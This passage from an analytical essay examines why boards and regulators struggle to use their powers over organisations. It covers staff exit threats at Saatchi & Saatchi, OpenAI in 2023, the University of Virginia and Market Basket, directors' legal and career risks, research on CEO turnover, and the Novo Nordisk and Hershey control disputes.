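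A regulator can also use a small penalty as an excuse to avoid a larger one. The government runs a program for the worst nursing homes, which it inspects more closely and is supposed to penalize more severely over time if they don't improve. HHS OIG's *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general, found that nearly two-thirds of the homes in the program improved enough to leave it but soon had the same kinds of problems. The program relied too heavily on fines, which don't require a home to change how it operates. The regulator also failed to increase penalties consistently, according to a summary by LeadingAge, a trade association. The regulator rejected the inspector general's advice to use more nonfinancial penalties, and the inspector general closed that recommendation in June 2026 without any action on it.

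A rule can prevent such bargaining by making the next step automatic, for example by halting the product after a third breach of the same condition. But officials may ignore the rule if they think the next step is too severe. Before 1987, federal rules called for expelling nursing homes that repeated certain violations without a good excuse. GAO's investigators found 49 inspections in which officials should have applied those rules, and officials had not followed them properly in any. Officials generally explained that expulsion was too harsh for most repeat violations.

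## The threat that staff will leave together

Even an overseer with a well-chosen power may have to back down at the fifth stage, when people retaliate. One of the most damaging forms of retaliation is the exit threat, in which staff, investors or partners say they will leave unless the overseer gives way. Exit threats are strongest at companies whose value lies mainly in their employees, because a board can't make employees stay.

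### Owning a business that can walk out

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the right to keep other people away from an asset. In one example, a luxury yacht has a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. For 100, the chef can learn a cuisine worth 240 to the customer but useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. The three would split the 240 equally, so the chef would get only 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, because other skippers are easy to find. The chef then gets 120, which makes the training worthwhile.

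The customer gets what he wants without giving an order because he controls the yacht, which the chef needs. An owner without such an asset has nothing to withhold, so Hart and Moore doubt that authority means much in a firm whose only assets are its people: "Authority over what? Control over what?"

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, describes how power can also come from controlling access to whatever the business can't do without, such as one person's talent. Their 2001 paper, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, gives the example of Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. Clients and colleagues had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, so he had power over the business that didn't come from owning it.

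In 1994, shareholders led by the American fund manager David Herro objected to a share-option deal for Maurice Saatchi worth an estimated $7.5 million. The company forced Saatchi to resign on 16 December, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Rival Agency Is Next Chapter In the Saatchi Saga*, and he soon announced a competing agency. Three top executives resigned within about a month, and The Independent reported that four more followed. *Saatchi to axe further 150 jobs* (Horsman, 1995) reported that by March 1995 the old agency had lost four accounts, including the confectionery company Mars's account, worth £30 million a year, and was cutting at least 150 more jobs.

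Zingales (2000) argues in *In Search of New Foundations* that the fund managers mistook their shares for control of the firm, and that much of the firm split away when they tried to use that control. He writes that the shareholders voted down the options at a general meeting. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits*, Saatchi told his staff at the time that "no shareholder vote has been taken" and that the investors had only threatened to call a meeting. Saatchi's version is probably right, since his staff could easily have checked it.

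The shareholders' decision may also have been less foolish than Zingales suggests. One critic of Saatchi told The Independent that 80% of institutional shareholders had wanted him to go and that the departing clients brought in little profit. Seven executives left, but the agency still had about 11,000 employees. Its owners had removed the chairman they no longer wanted and kept most of the business, which they could not have done if nearly everyone had left.

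### What makes a mass threat believable

A threat by hundreds of people to quit is easy to doubt, because each can sign a letter and then stay. Four conditions make it more believable.

- An employer is ready to take everyone. Otherwise the staff would be competing with each other for jobs, and the slowest would have none.
- Everyone expects to lose something if the overseer wins, so that even people who don't care about the dispute have a reason to join.
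- People can see how many others have joined. Few want to be among ten who leave a company of a thousand, or among ten who remain.
- There is a deadline, which stops people from waiting to see what happens and gives the overseer little time to win them back.

A letter can also gain signatures because staff can see how many colleagues have already signed. In a company of 100 people, for example, 20 might sign whatever the others do, while the rest wait until enough colleagues have signed.

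| Number of people | Sign once the list has | Total after they sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 names | 20 |
| 20 | 20 names | 40 |
| 25 | 40 names | 65 |
| 30 | 60 names | 95 |
| 5 | Never sign | 95 |

The letter gets 95 names, although only 20 people would have signed it if no one else had. If one of those 20 had held back, it would have stopped at 19, because the next group would sign only after 20 others had. Almost the same opinions can therefore produce a near-unanimous revolt or a failed petition. Timing matters just as much, because winning over one of the 20 after all 95 had signed would have left 94 names, enough to keep the others on the list.

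The final count can also overstate conviction because an employee risks little by signing if the threat seems likely to work. Suppose changing jobs would cost her $100,000, and she sees a 5% chance that the board will hold out and she will have to go. Signing then has an expected cost of $5,000, which she may gladly accept to stand with her colleagues. As more people sign, the board looks more likely to give way, and the expected cost falls.

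### The letter at OpenAI

News reports give different numbers of signatures on the letter that OpenAI's staff sent to the board on Monday 20 November 2023, mostly because people kept signing it. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported around 500 names at first, including several executives, and more than 700 by the afternoon. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730, and other accounts give 738 or 745. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day, or 97% of about 770 employees. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), but a few false names would hardly change the share of staff who signed.

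Microsoft had promised on Sunday to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI staff who wanted to come, and the letter that staff signed mentioned the offer, as City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing hardware and used its models in its own products, so staff who moved there would have lost less than workers who leave behind the equipment their jobs depend on. Other companies were also recruiting, including Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries.

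Keeping the promise could have been expensive for Microsoft. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, pointed out that Microsoft might still owe OpenAI billions while paying for a second research group, and that part of its investment could become worthless. But Microsoft would have to hire everyone only if the threat failed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman at either company, and the offer made Altman's return to OpenAI more likely.

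Employees also stood to lose money if Altman didn't return. Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and nobody had been paid. Shontell judged it "as good as dead" without Altman, and it was back on after he returned. So even an employee with no opinion of Altman's honesty could have a strong reason to want him back. The shares mattered less to recent recruits, who presumably had fewer to sell.

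News outlets updated the count of signatures through the day, and several employees posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." By Monday night only about 23 people had not signed, which made not signing more conspicuous than signing.

The deadline was the weakest of the four conditions. The letter said that staff would leave "imminently" but gave no date, and InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signers as writing that they "may choose to resign". Most of the pressure to act quickly came from outside the company. Investors were considering legal action, one of them "as soon as tomorrow", and customers were contacting competitors such as Anthropic and Cohere. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that on Monday the directors were still prepared to test whether staff would quit.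 The next day, the directors agreed to Altman's return.

Accounts differ on how many signers meant it. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was "united". Helen Toner, who lost her board seat in the revolt, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. The Irish Times reported that staff had also pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Shontell, an editor, understood from unnamed sources that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter.

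Both accounts can be true, because sincere supporters may have signed first and people who were afraid, indifferent or worried about their shares may have signed later. Most of the staff probably did want Altman back. The 97% is much weaker evidence of how strongly they wanted it, or of how many would have gone to work at Microsoft.

### A university and a supermarket chain

Boards have also reversed themselves when no rival employer was waiting to hire the staff. On 10 June 2012 the University of Virginia announced that its president, Teresa Sullivan, would step down after less than two years. Helen Dragas, who headed the governing board, had privately lined up the other members' support without a formal vote, and at first gave only general reasons about the pace of change. The faculty senate declared that it had no confidence in the board, and deans and donors objected. The dean the board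 chose as interim president soon suspended his acceptance. On 26 June the board, including Dragas, voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

No other university could have hired Virginia's professors as a group, and few of the professors could have moved within weeks. But tenure let many of them protest without risking their jobs. The state's governor, Bob McDonnell, set the deadline, saying he would ask the entire board to resign unless it settled the matter by 26 June. Virginia's board therefore gave way partly because the governor could replace it. Nobody had that power over OpenAI's directors, so the staff's threat explains more of why they gave way.

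Two feuding branches of the Demoulas family owned Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with 71 stores and about 25,000 workers. In June 2014 a board controlled by one branch dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who belonged to the other. Workers feared that the new managers would end the chain's generous profit sharing and low prices. In July warehouse workers and drivers stopped most deliveries, and customers began a boycott. At the end of August the rival branch agreed to sell its 50.5% of the company to Arthur T.'s side for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned.

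These workers had no union and nowhere to go together, and the company fired eight of the protest's organizers. Most of the workers stayed and stopped the business from working. Customers left, since they could easily shop elsewhere. Everyone could see from the empty shelves how far the protest had spread, and fresh food that a grocer can't sell spoils within days. Overseers can therefore face a mass exit of customers even if the staff can't afford to quit.

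The settlement also depended on the other branch being willing to sell control to Demoulas. Nobody could have bought out OpenAI's independent directors this way, because they owned no shares.

### Market Basket's second dispute

In May 2025 a different Market Basket board suspended Demoulas, two of his children and several executives. It accused him of preparing another work stoppage and of resisting its oversight, including by withholding information and refusing to plan properly for a successor. He denied planning a stoppage, and his side called the investigation a pretext for a takeover. After mediation failed, the board dismissed him in September and asked a Delaware court to confirm the dismissal. There was no walkout or boycott on the scale of 2014, and at the end of 2025 the stores were open and Demoulas was still out.

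| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who opposed Demoulas | The rival branch of the family | His three sisters, who had sided with him in 2014 |
| Could he buy control? | Yes, the rival branch would sell | The sisters held a majority and had not agreed to sell |
| Likely organizers | At work when the protest began | Suspended before a protest could start |
| Workers' fears | Loss of profit sharing and low prices | The board promised to keep both |
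| Customers | Many stayed away for weeks | Most kept shopping |

The board's promise probably mattered a good deal, because workers who had feared a shared loss in 2014 could expect the same pay under a different chief executive in 2025. The suspensions removed people who could have been the first to sign a protest or, in this case, to stop trucks. Some of the suspended executives had helped lead the 2014 protest. The board also gave its reasons on the first day and had a senior executive ready to run the company.

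It's hard to say which of these changes mattered most, because they happened at the same time. Some workers may also have been tired of a family quarrel that had already disrupted their work for weeks. Suspending organizers before they have done anything sets a troubling precedent, because a board could use it against employees with a legitimate complaint as easily as against a chief executive's loyalists.

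### When staff want more caution

Employees don't always take management's side. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US military over how the military could use Anthropic's AI. They asked their employers to take a stricter line with a powerful customer. An overseer that wanted the same thing could have pointed to them as allies.

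But the letter stated support without threatening a mass exit, which would have been harder to organize. A restriction on military sales would, if anything, make employees' shares less valuable, so colleagues who don't care about the issue have no financial reason to sign. Fried and Reiter cite a related worry in the legal literature, that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. Staff who want more caution may also have no equivalent of Microsoft to go to, because a competitor that hired them for that reason would probably have to be more cautious itself. These obstacles make a revolt against restraint easier to start than one in favor of it, even if the staff are evenly split.

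### Preparing for the threat

A board can try to weaken an exit threat before it makes an unpopular decision. The easiest way is to explain its reasons on the first day. In the example above, the explanation needs to win over only one of the 20 committed signers at the start. OpenAI's staff complained in their letter that the board had not made its reasons clear, and Dragas's vague statements didn't help her at Virginia. But an employee who fully believes the explanation may still sign to save her shares, and a board can't always publish its evidence without exposing the people who supplied it.

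The board could also have an outside firm run an anonymous ballot of staff. This would separate people who want the chief executive back from those who signed because everyone else had. The result might still go against the board. If 80% of employees said privately that they trusted the chief executive, that would be important evidence, since staff see far more of him than the directors do, and giving way could then be good judgment.

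A board that removes a leader needs a successor in place who is willing to defend the decision. OpenAI's first interim chief executive signed the letter against the board. Within a day of the second's appointment, Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on him to quit. Virginia's interim president stepped back within days. Approaching a successor beforehand increases the risk of a leak, but if the board can't find anyone inside the organization to take the job, it learns that the rest of the staff are likely to oppose the removal too.

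Companies can also use pay to keep staff. Rajan and Zingales recommend giving employees shares that become theirs only if they stay for some years. This works well against individual departures, because someone who leaves alone gives up shares in a healthy company, but it works badly against a mass exit. If an employee expects everyone else to go, the shares she would forfeit are nearly worthless, so they no longer give her a reason to stay.

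The timing of a share sale matters for the same reason. Suppose an OpenAI employee had shares worth $2 million at the sale price and thought they would be worth $200,000 if Altman stayed away. His dismissal would cost her $1.8 million, or only $900,000 if she had already sold half her shares at the full price. The board acted two weeks before the sale closed, when staff had close to the most to lose. Waiting until the sale was over would have helped the board, but employees with cash from the sale could also better afford to quit, and Altman might have learned of the plan in the meantime.

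Legal restrictions on leaving are less promising. Managers at Saatchi & Saatchi said they would fight departing executives' attempts to join the new agency, but the new agency still took some of Saatchi & Saatchi's most important accounts. California, where OpenAI is based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from working for a competitor.

Rajan and Zingales think Saatchi's directors should have acted much earlier, by taking part in decisions about who reported to whom and which executives dealt with which clients. More of the staff and clients would then have had ties to the firm as a whole instead of depending on one man. They concede that this much involvement may not be worthwhile. Directors who meet a few times a year could more realistically get to know the ten or twenty people whom the rest of the staff would follow, and make sure those people know them personally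 too.

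## Personal legal, financial and career risk

During the revolt at OpenAI, some of those who wanted Altman back also threatened the directors personally with legal trouble. A director who opposes management may have to pay damages and lawyers' bills and spend months answering questions under oath. He can also lose his seat and its fees, his reputation, and the chance to join other boards. But the risk of paying damages is much smaller than many directors believe, and the law is often harder on directors who do nothing than on those who object.

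### How Delaware law protects directors

Suppose a board cancels a product that management wanted to launch. A competitor takes the market, the company loses $500 million, and a stockholder sues the directors for carelessness. In Delaware, the stockholder has to overcome several legal protections before any director has to pay damages.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed were the company's interests. Unless a stockholder can show otherwise, for example by proving a conflict of interest or gross negligence, the court won't judge whether the directors' decision was wise, and this applies equally to refusing a proposal and approving one.

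A clause in the company's charter usually protects directors from having to pay damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. Delaware has allowed these clauses since 1986, and most large companies have adopted one. They don't cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law.

Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. They must reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care. Management can choose the expert, so a board that accepts a safety report from management's specialists is usually safe from damages even if no director could have judged the report. A board that hires its own advisers before overruling management gets the same protection. Delaware courts look favorably on such consultation, according to a commentary by practicing lawyers in LegalTech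 News (2024).

Indemnification is the company's promise to pay a director's legal costs and, within limits, damages. The company typically pays the lawyers during the case. It can't cover damages in a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, because the company would be paying itself. Directors' insurance can cover those damages and can also pay when the company is bankrupt.

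Nonprofit directors in Delaware have largely the same duties as their business counterparts. LegalTech News cites *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the state's supreme court judged them by standards developed for business directors. The main difference is that a charity has no stockholders to sue them, so enforcement falls mostly to the state attorney general, who has many charities to watch. A 1997 federal law also protects unpaid volunteers from many ordinary negligence claims, though not from claims by the charity itself.

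Trustees traditionally face stricter rules than directors. Courts expect them to act with ordinary prudence and have been less willing to excuse an honest mistake. The trust's founding document can waive liability for carelessness, but generally not for bad faith or reckless indifference. Trustees can recover proper expenses from the trust's property, but this helps little if the trust owns almost nothing. A trustee has reason to read the waiver and ask who pays for the lawyers before taking the job.

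### Thirteen cases in 26 years

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, tried to find every case since 1980, excluding insider trading, in which an outside director of an American public company had personally paid damages or legal costs. Public records rarely show who paid a settlement, so they searched court decisions, regulators' announcements and the press, then interviewed senior lawyers at 24 firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mostly represent defendants or insurers. They also interviewed executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers.

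Black and colleagues found 13 cases in which directors paid in the 26 years to the end of 2005. Investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004. Even if all 13 payments are counted against those 14 years of suits, directors paid in only about 0.4% of them. Black and colleagues may have missed some confidential settlements, but they would have had to miss a great many for such payments to be common.

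Ten of the 13 cases involved failures of oversight. The largest payments followed the collapses of WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million to investors, and Enron's directors paid another $1.5 million over employees' pensions. In both cases the lead plaintiff insisted that the directors pay personally.

Trans Union was the only solvent company of the ten. Its directors had approved its sale without informing themselves properly, and Delaware's supreme court ruled against them in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The case settled for $23.5 million, of which insurance covered $10 million. The family that had bought the company paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Trans Union's chief executive made the gift for several directors who would have struggled to afford it. In 1986 Delaware's legislature passed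 the law allowing charter waivers.

The other nine companies were insolvent and so couldn't indemnify anyone. Black and colleagues describe two ways in which directors then end up paying.

- In a "perfect storm", the likely damages exceed the insurance, the plaintiffs have an unusually strong claim, and the people most at fault have money worth pursuing. The strong claim is typically about false statements in a share offering, where plaintiffs don't have to prove that a director intended any fraud.
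- A director who "can't afford to win" has little or no insurance, so even a successful defense would cost him more than settling.

Baldwin-United, an insurance company that sold directors' insurance, had bought none for its own board. Its directors paid their own legal expenses.

The study is 20 years old, and Black was a paid expert witness for a director in one of the cases then pending. But the reasons it gives for the low number are mostly legal rules and insurance practices that still exist. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a shorter paper by the same three scholars, found a very low risk in other countries too, although their laws differ greatly.

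Directors' fear of having to pay personally is understandable but harder to justify. Lawsuits are public and common, while the documents that would show an insurer paying are often confidential. WorldCom and Enron, in which directors did pay personally, were exceptions, but they were widely publicized and law firms wrote to clients about them. Even specialists fairly often told Black and colleagues that a director had paid personally, and the researchers then learned from someone else that insurance or the company had covered it.

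Fear of damages therefore explains little of the deference if directors understand the risk. It could still influence directors who overestimate the risk, but it may not make them defer. No director in the 13 cases is reported to have paid for blocking management's plans. Most paid because something went wrong while they were supposed to be watching, so fear of damages gives directors some reason to ask more questions.

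Losing a seat is a more realistic worry than paying damages. Suppose a director earns $300,000 a year and expects to serve five more years. If objecting raises his chance of losing the seat by 10 percentage points, it costs him $150,000 on average. If objecting also raises his chance of having to pay $1 million in damages by 0.1 percentage points, that adds $1,000.

### Liability for failing to watch

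Caremark, an American health care company, pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors for letting it happen. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but said that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts it to such problems. Directors can be liable if they make no such effort or consciously ignore the system they have. Delaware's supreme court later classed both failures as breaches of the duty of loyalty, and a company's charter can't waive liability for those.

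Plaintiffs rarely won these cases, and judges usually dismissed them early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a case could survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had received repeated warnings, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

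Boeing's stockholders used the same argument after the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their main claims against the directors proceed. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the directors had relied on management to raise the subject when it chose. The case settled later that year for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the whole sum to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

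These cases probably encourage boards to create committees and demand regular reports, which helps with the first of the five stages but less with the later ones. A board that receives and discusses a safety report every quarter has little to fear from *Caremark*, even if it always accepts management's conclusion, because courts punish directors for making no effort to oversee the company. When insurers pay, directors' remaining reasons to take care are embarrassment, lost time and conscience.

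### What happens to Chinese directors who object

How much dissent harms directors' careers is hard to measure in the United States because companies don't publish how directors vote. Chinese listed companies have had to disclose independent directors' objections since 2004. The findings of two studies of these disclosures seem to conflict on what happens to directors who object.

Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that independent directors tend to object once the chair who appointed them has left, or within 60 days of their own or the chair's departure. They take this as evidence that directors normally support the chair in return for their appointment. In a 2013 version of the paper, those last 60 days made up 4% of directors' average time in office but contained 27% of the dissent, about nine times the rate during the rest of their service. Even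 then, directors usually gave mild reasons and seldom criticized management openly.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted no. Such votes occurred at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway. To see who objects, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so the differences they found can't be due to objectors sitting on worse boards.

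| | Ma and Khanna | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When directors object | After the chair who appointed them leaves, or just before a departure | More often in their second and last term |
| Who objects | Directors with foreign experience, but lawyers no more than others | Younger and better-known directors, and especially lawyers |
| Who keeps quiet | Directors whose tie to the chair is intact | Heads of other companies, and directors with social ties to the company's leaders |
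| Effect on careers | More exits from board work, and an estimated loss of over 10% of yearly income (2013 version) | More early departures, but 0.15 more new seats elsewhere within three years |

Across the studies, directors speak more freely when the people running the company can no longer do much for them. Chinese rules limit independent directors to two three-year terms at a company, so a director in the second term can't be given a third.

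They also agree that a director who objects can lose his current seat. Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of objectors left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors. Companies reappointed 44.6% of objectors and 55.6% of the others. For a director hoping for a second term, that 11-point gap is an average loss of 0.11 of a seat, which offsets most of the 0.15 gained elsewhere. Objecting is the biggest gamble for little-known directors, who were more likely both to lose their current seat and to gain new ones.

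The two studies may disagree about objectors' later careers partly because they compare objectors with different directors. Jiang and colleagues compared them with silent directors on the same board. Suppose that over three years directors at trouble-free companies gain 0.5 new seats on average, silent directors at a troubled company gain 0.25, and the one who objected gains 0.4. The objector gains 0.15 more seats than his silent colleagues but 0.1 fewer than directors at trouble-free companies. Both studies could then be right, since dissent would help a director on a troubled company's board but not fully make up for having served on it.

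According to Jiang and colleagues, Ma and Khanna also used different evidence: formal opinions that independent directors issue jointly, not votes. Directors who object just before leaving may have already been planning to give up board work, in which case dissent didn't cause their exit. Jiang and colleagues found no sign of this among objectors with several board seats, who left their other boards about as often as fellow directors did.

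*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018), a third study, supports the gloomier view. It found that when a director in China publicly objected at one company, share prices rose at the other companies where he served, apparently because investors valued having him there. But he tended to lose board seats, probably because the controlling shareholders who choose directors there didn't want a critic.

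Directors who dissented were less likely to be punished by regulators. At companies that the authorities punished, 44% of independent directors were also penalized. Jiang and colleagues estimate that objecting cut that chance to about 31%. At Xinjiang Tunhe, which had published false accounts, the regulator punished the directors and top executives but spared Du Houwen, an independent director who could show that he had objected.

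These results may not carry over to American boards. Executives of other companies hold about half of independent seats in the United States but only 14% in the Chinese sample, and they were among the directors least willing to object. A director who objects may therefore find fewer sympathetic boards in the United States. The rewards for dissent also depend on outside scrutiny. Cao, Xuan and colleagues found in *Governance by One-Lot Shares* that independent directors at some Chinese companies cast more dissenting votes after a quasi-official investor bought a few shares in those companies. Directors whom the investor publicly questioned later lost board seats, so staying silent had also become a career risk.

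### Legal threats against OpenAI's directors

Tong, Hu and Godoy reported in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* that on 20 November 2023, investors in OpenAI were working with lawyers to study their options against the board. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that one person involved expected several venture capital firms to contribute to a lawsuit, though it wasn't clear what they would allege. No such suit is known to have followed, and the investors had little loss left to sue over once Altman returned as CEO.

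The directors also heard legal warnings from inside the company. One was the accusation by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Another came from an OpenAI lawyer who, according to Helen Toner, told her she would breach her fiduciary duty if she didn't resign immediately, because the dismissal might bring the company down. She called this an "intimidation tactic", as Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. The lawyer may have believed the claim, but it was legally very doubtful. Directors don't breach their duty just because a decision turns out badly, and nothing generally obliges them to resign when staff or investors object.

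Investors would have had trouble establishing a right to sue because they had invested in the subsidiary and held no shares in the nonprofit. "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor," the law professor Minor Myers told Reuters. Another law professor, Paul Weitzel, thought they would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to bring one.

Lawyers writing in LegalTech News doubted that Delaware law lets directors serve humanity "to the exclusion of" the interests of investors and employees. Fried and Reiter, who otherwise criticize the board, conclude that such directors may put the mission above profit, whatever duties they owe. Fried and Reiter's reading seems better, since OpenAI had told investors before they paid that the mission could come first. The directors also had no evident financial interest in the outcome, so a claim of disloyalty would have been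 hard to prove.

A claim of carelessness had more to support it. The directors acted fast, and LegalTech News suspected they had taken little or no outside advice. Sutskever's later testimony about unchecked secondhand claims would have helped a plaintiff. But a court would have looked for gross negligence, and WilmerHale's review found that the board acted within its broad discretion.

The executives' argument was stronger than the investors' because it didn't depend on profit. The business was by far the nonprofit's most valuable asset, and an attorney general could have asked how losing it would serve the charity's purpose. The directors would have needed a convincing answer. Toner argued that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, which at least addressed that question.

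Employees' threat to leave for Microsoft also made the risk of a lawsuit more serious for the directors. If OpenAI had collapsed, its promise to cover their legal costs might have become worthless, and they would have depended on whatever insurance they had. Defending even a weak suit could then have been expensive for them.

There is little sign that this fear decided the outcome. Toner rejected the lawyer's warning, and the directors were reportedly still willing on Monday to see whether staff would quit. But the warning came from a lawyer for the company, whose executives wanted the board gone. A board planning to dismiss a chief executive should first hire its own lawyer and check that its insurance would still pay if the company failed. Both steps cost little compared with what is at stake, and they would help directors judge such a warning on its merits.

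## Overseers who used their power, and the case that they can do too much

Although a veto can fail in many ways, overseers do sometimes act. Company boards part with unsuccessful chief executives fairly often, and some foundations have forced through much larger changes.

### How often poor results cost chief executives their jobs

Most studies of American companies classify 13% to 21% of chief executive departures as forced. Companies don't have to say why a chief executive left, and both the company and the executive usually want the exit to look voluntary. So researchers infer the reason from press reports, the timing of the announcement and the executive's age. The usual method treats almost everyone who leaves at 60 or older as retiring, but executives of that age leave more often when the company is doing badly.

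*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates how many chief executives left who would have stayed if results had been good, without guessing at motives. It covers about 3,000 American companies from 1993 to 2011. When a company's shares were in the best-performing tenth, its chief executive had about a 7.7% chance of leaving that year. The paper treats those departures as unrelated to performance, since people also retire from successful companies. In the worst-performing tenth, the chance was about 18.7%. Some of those executives would have left anyway, so the chance that poor results caused a departure was (18.7 − 7.7) / (100 − 7.7), or about 12% a year.

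That chance averaged 4.4% a year across all levels of performance. The total departure rate was 11.7%, so poor results explained about 38% of departures. This estimate is probably too low, because even in the top tenth a few executives might have stayed if results had been better still. A second method, which allows for that, gives 55%.

The estimate includes executives who gave up or retired early after bad results, not just those who were dismissed, and it leaves out those whom boards fired over a scandal. Even in the worst tenth, more than four out of five chief executives kept their jobs through the year.

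The findings also weaken some of the evidence that chief executives become harder to remove the longer they serve. Forced departures, as usually counted, fall from 4.6% in an executive's second year to 1.0% a year from the seventeenth year on. Departures caused by poor performance fall only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Much of the apparent safety of long-serving executives comes from researchers counting their departures as retirements.

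Recent counts of fired CEOs depend heavily on how firing is defined. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) classes 39.8% of that year's CEO departures from about 3,000 American companies as forced, up from 18.7% in 2017. The firm scores each exit on signs such as short notice and a weak share price, so a CEO who retires suddenly after a bad year may count as fired. According to StrongYes, boards led the removal in only 9% of the 2025 departures that the search firm Russell Reynolds Associates tracked at large companies worldwide. Gentry (2021) notes that most researchers collect their own data on dismissals and have had no way to compare their classifications.

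More CEO departures don't necessarily mean stricter boards. OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025), a summary of research by the Conference Board and two consulting firms, reports that 14% of the worst-performing quarter of S&P 500 companies changed chief executives in 2025, down from 18% a year earlier. Among the rest, the rate rose from 7% to 12%. The fall at the weakest companies was only about five people, but the overall rise clearly came from companies that were doing better.

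Pressure from shareholders seems to make boards stricter. Jenter and Lewellen found that when activist investors campaigned for changes at a company, chief executives lost their jobs over smaller falls in performance. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* reports that the bank Barclays counted a record 32 chief executives who resigned in 2025 within a year of such a campaign.

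Boards are in a good position to act in these cases. Everyone can see the share price, investors want the same thing as the board, and plenty of people would like the job. Overseers who guard something other than short-term profit often lack these advantages.

### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk through a little over a quarter of its shares, which carry about 77% of the votes. The foundation's purposes are to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research and other good causes.

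By 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its shares had lost more than half their value in a year. In May Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company for 16 years, began attending board meetings as an observer. He thought the board had been slow to recognize changes in the American market and wanted to replace much of it. The directors proposed adding a few people and otherwise keeping the board the same for continuity.

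In October the company's chair and six other directors announced they would step down because the two sides could not agree. In November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chair. Some investors objected to one person chairing both bodies, but they could not outvote the foundation. The old directors' argument for continuity was reasonable, and winning the vote doesn't show that the foundation was right.

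The Hershey Trust had just as many votes in 2002 but failed to sell the Hershey chocolate company. The trust supports a school for children from poor families and held about 77% of the company's votes. More than half of its assets were in Hershey shares, so in July its trustees began looking for a buyer to spread the risk. Workers and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested that a new owner might close factories. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale, and the court did so temporarily in September. Later that month the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale, turning down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

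*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, examines Hershey's share price, which rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the proposed sale and fell to $65 after the trustees gave up. It estimates that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself. These figures don't include what the town might have lost if the sale had gone through. But the trustees' duty was to the school, and on that measure the sale looked like a good decision that outsiders prevented.

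The trust kept its power over the company. In 2007, after weak results, it replaced most of the company's directors, and this time neither the attorney general nor the town blocked it. A controlling shareholder can therefore be almost impossible to defeat inside the company but still lose in court.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

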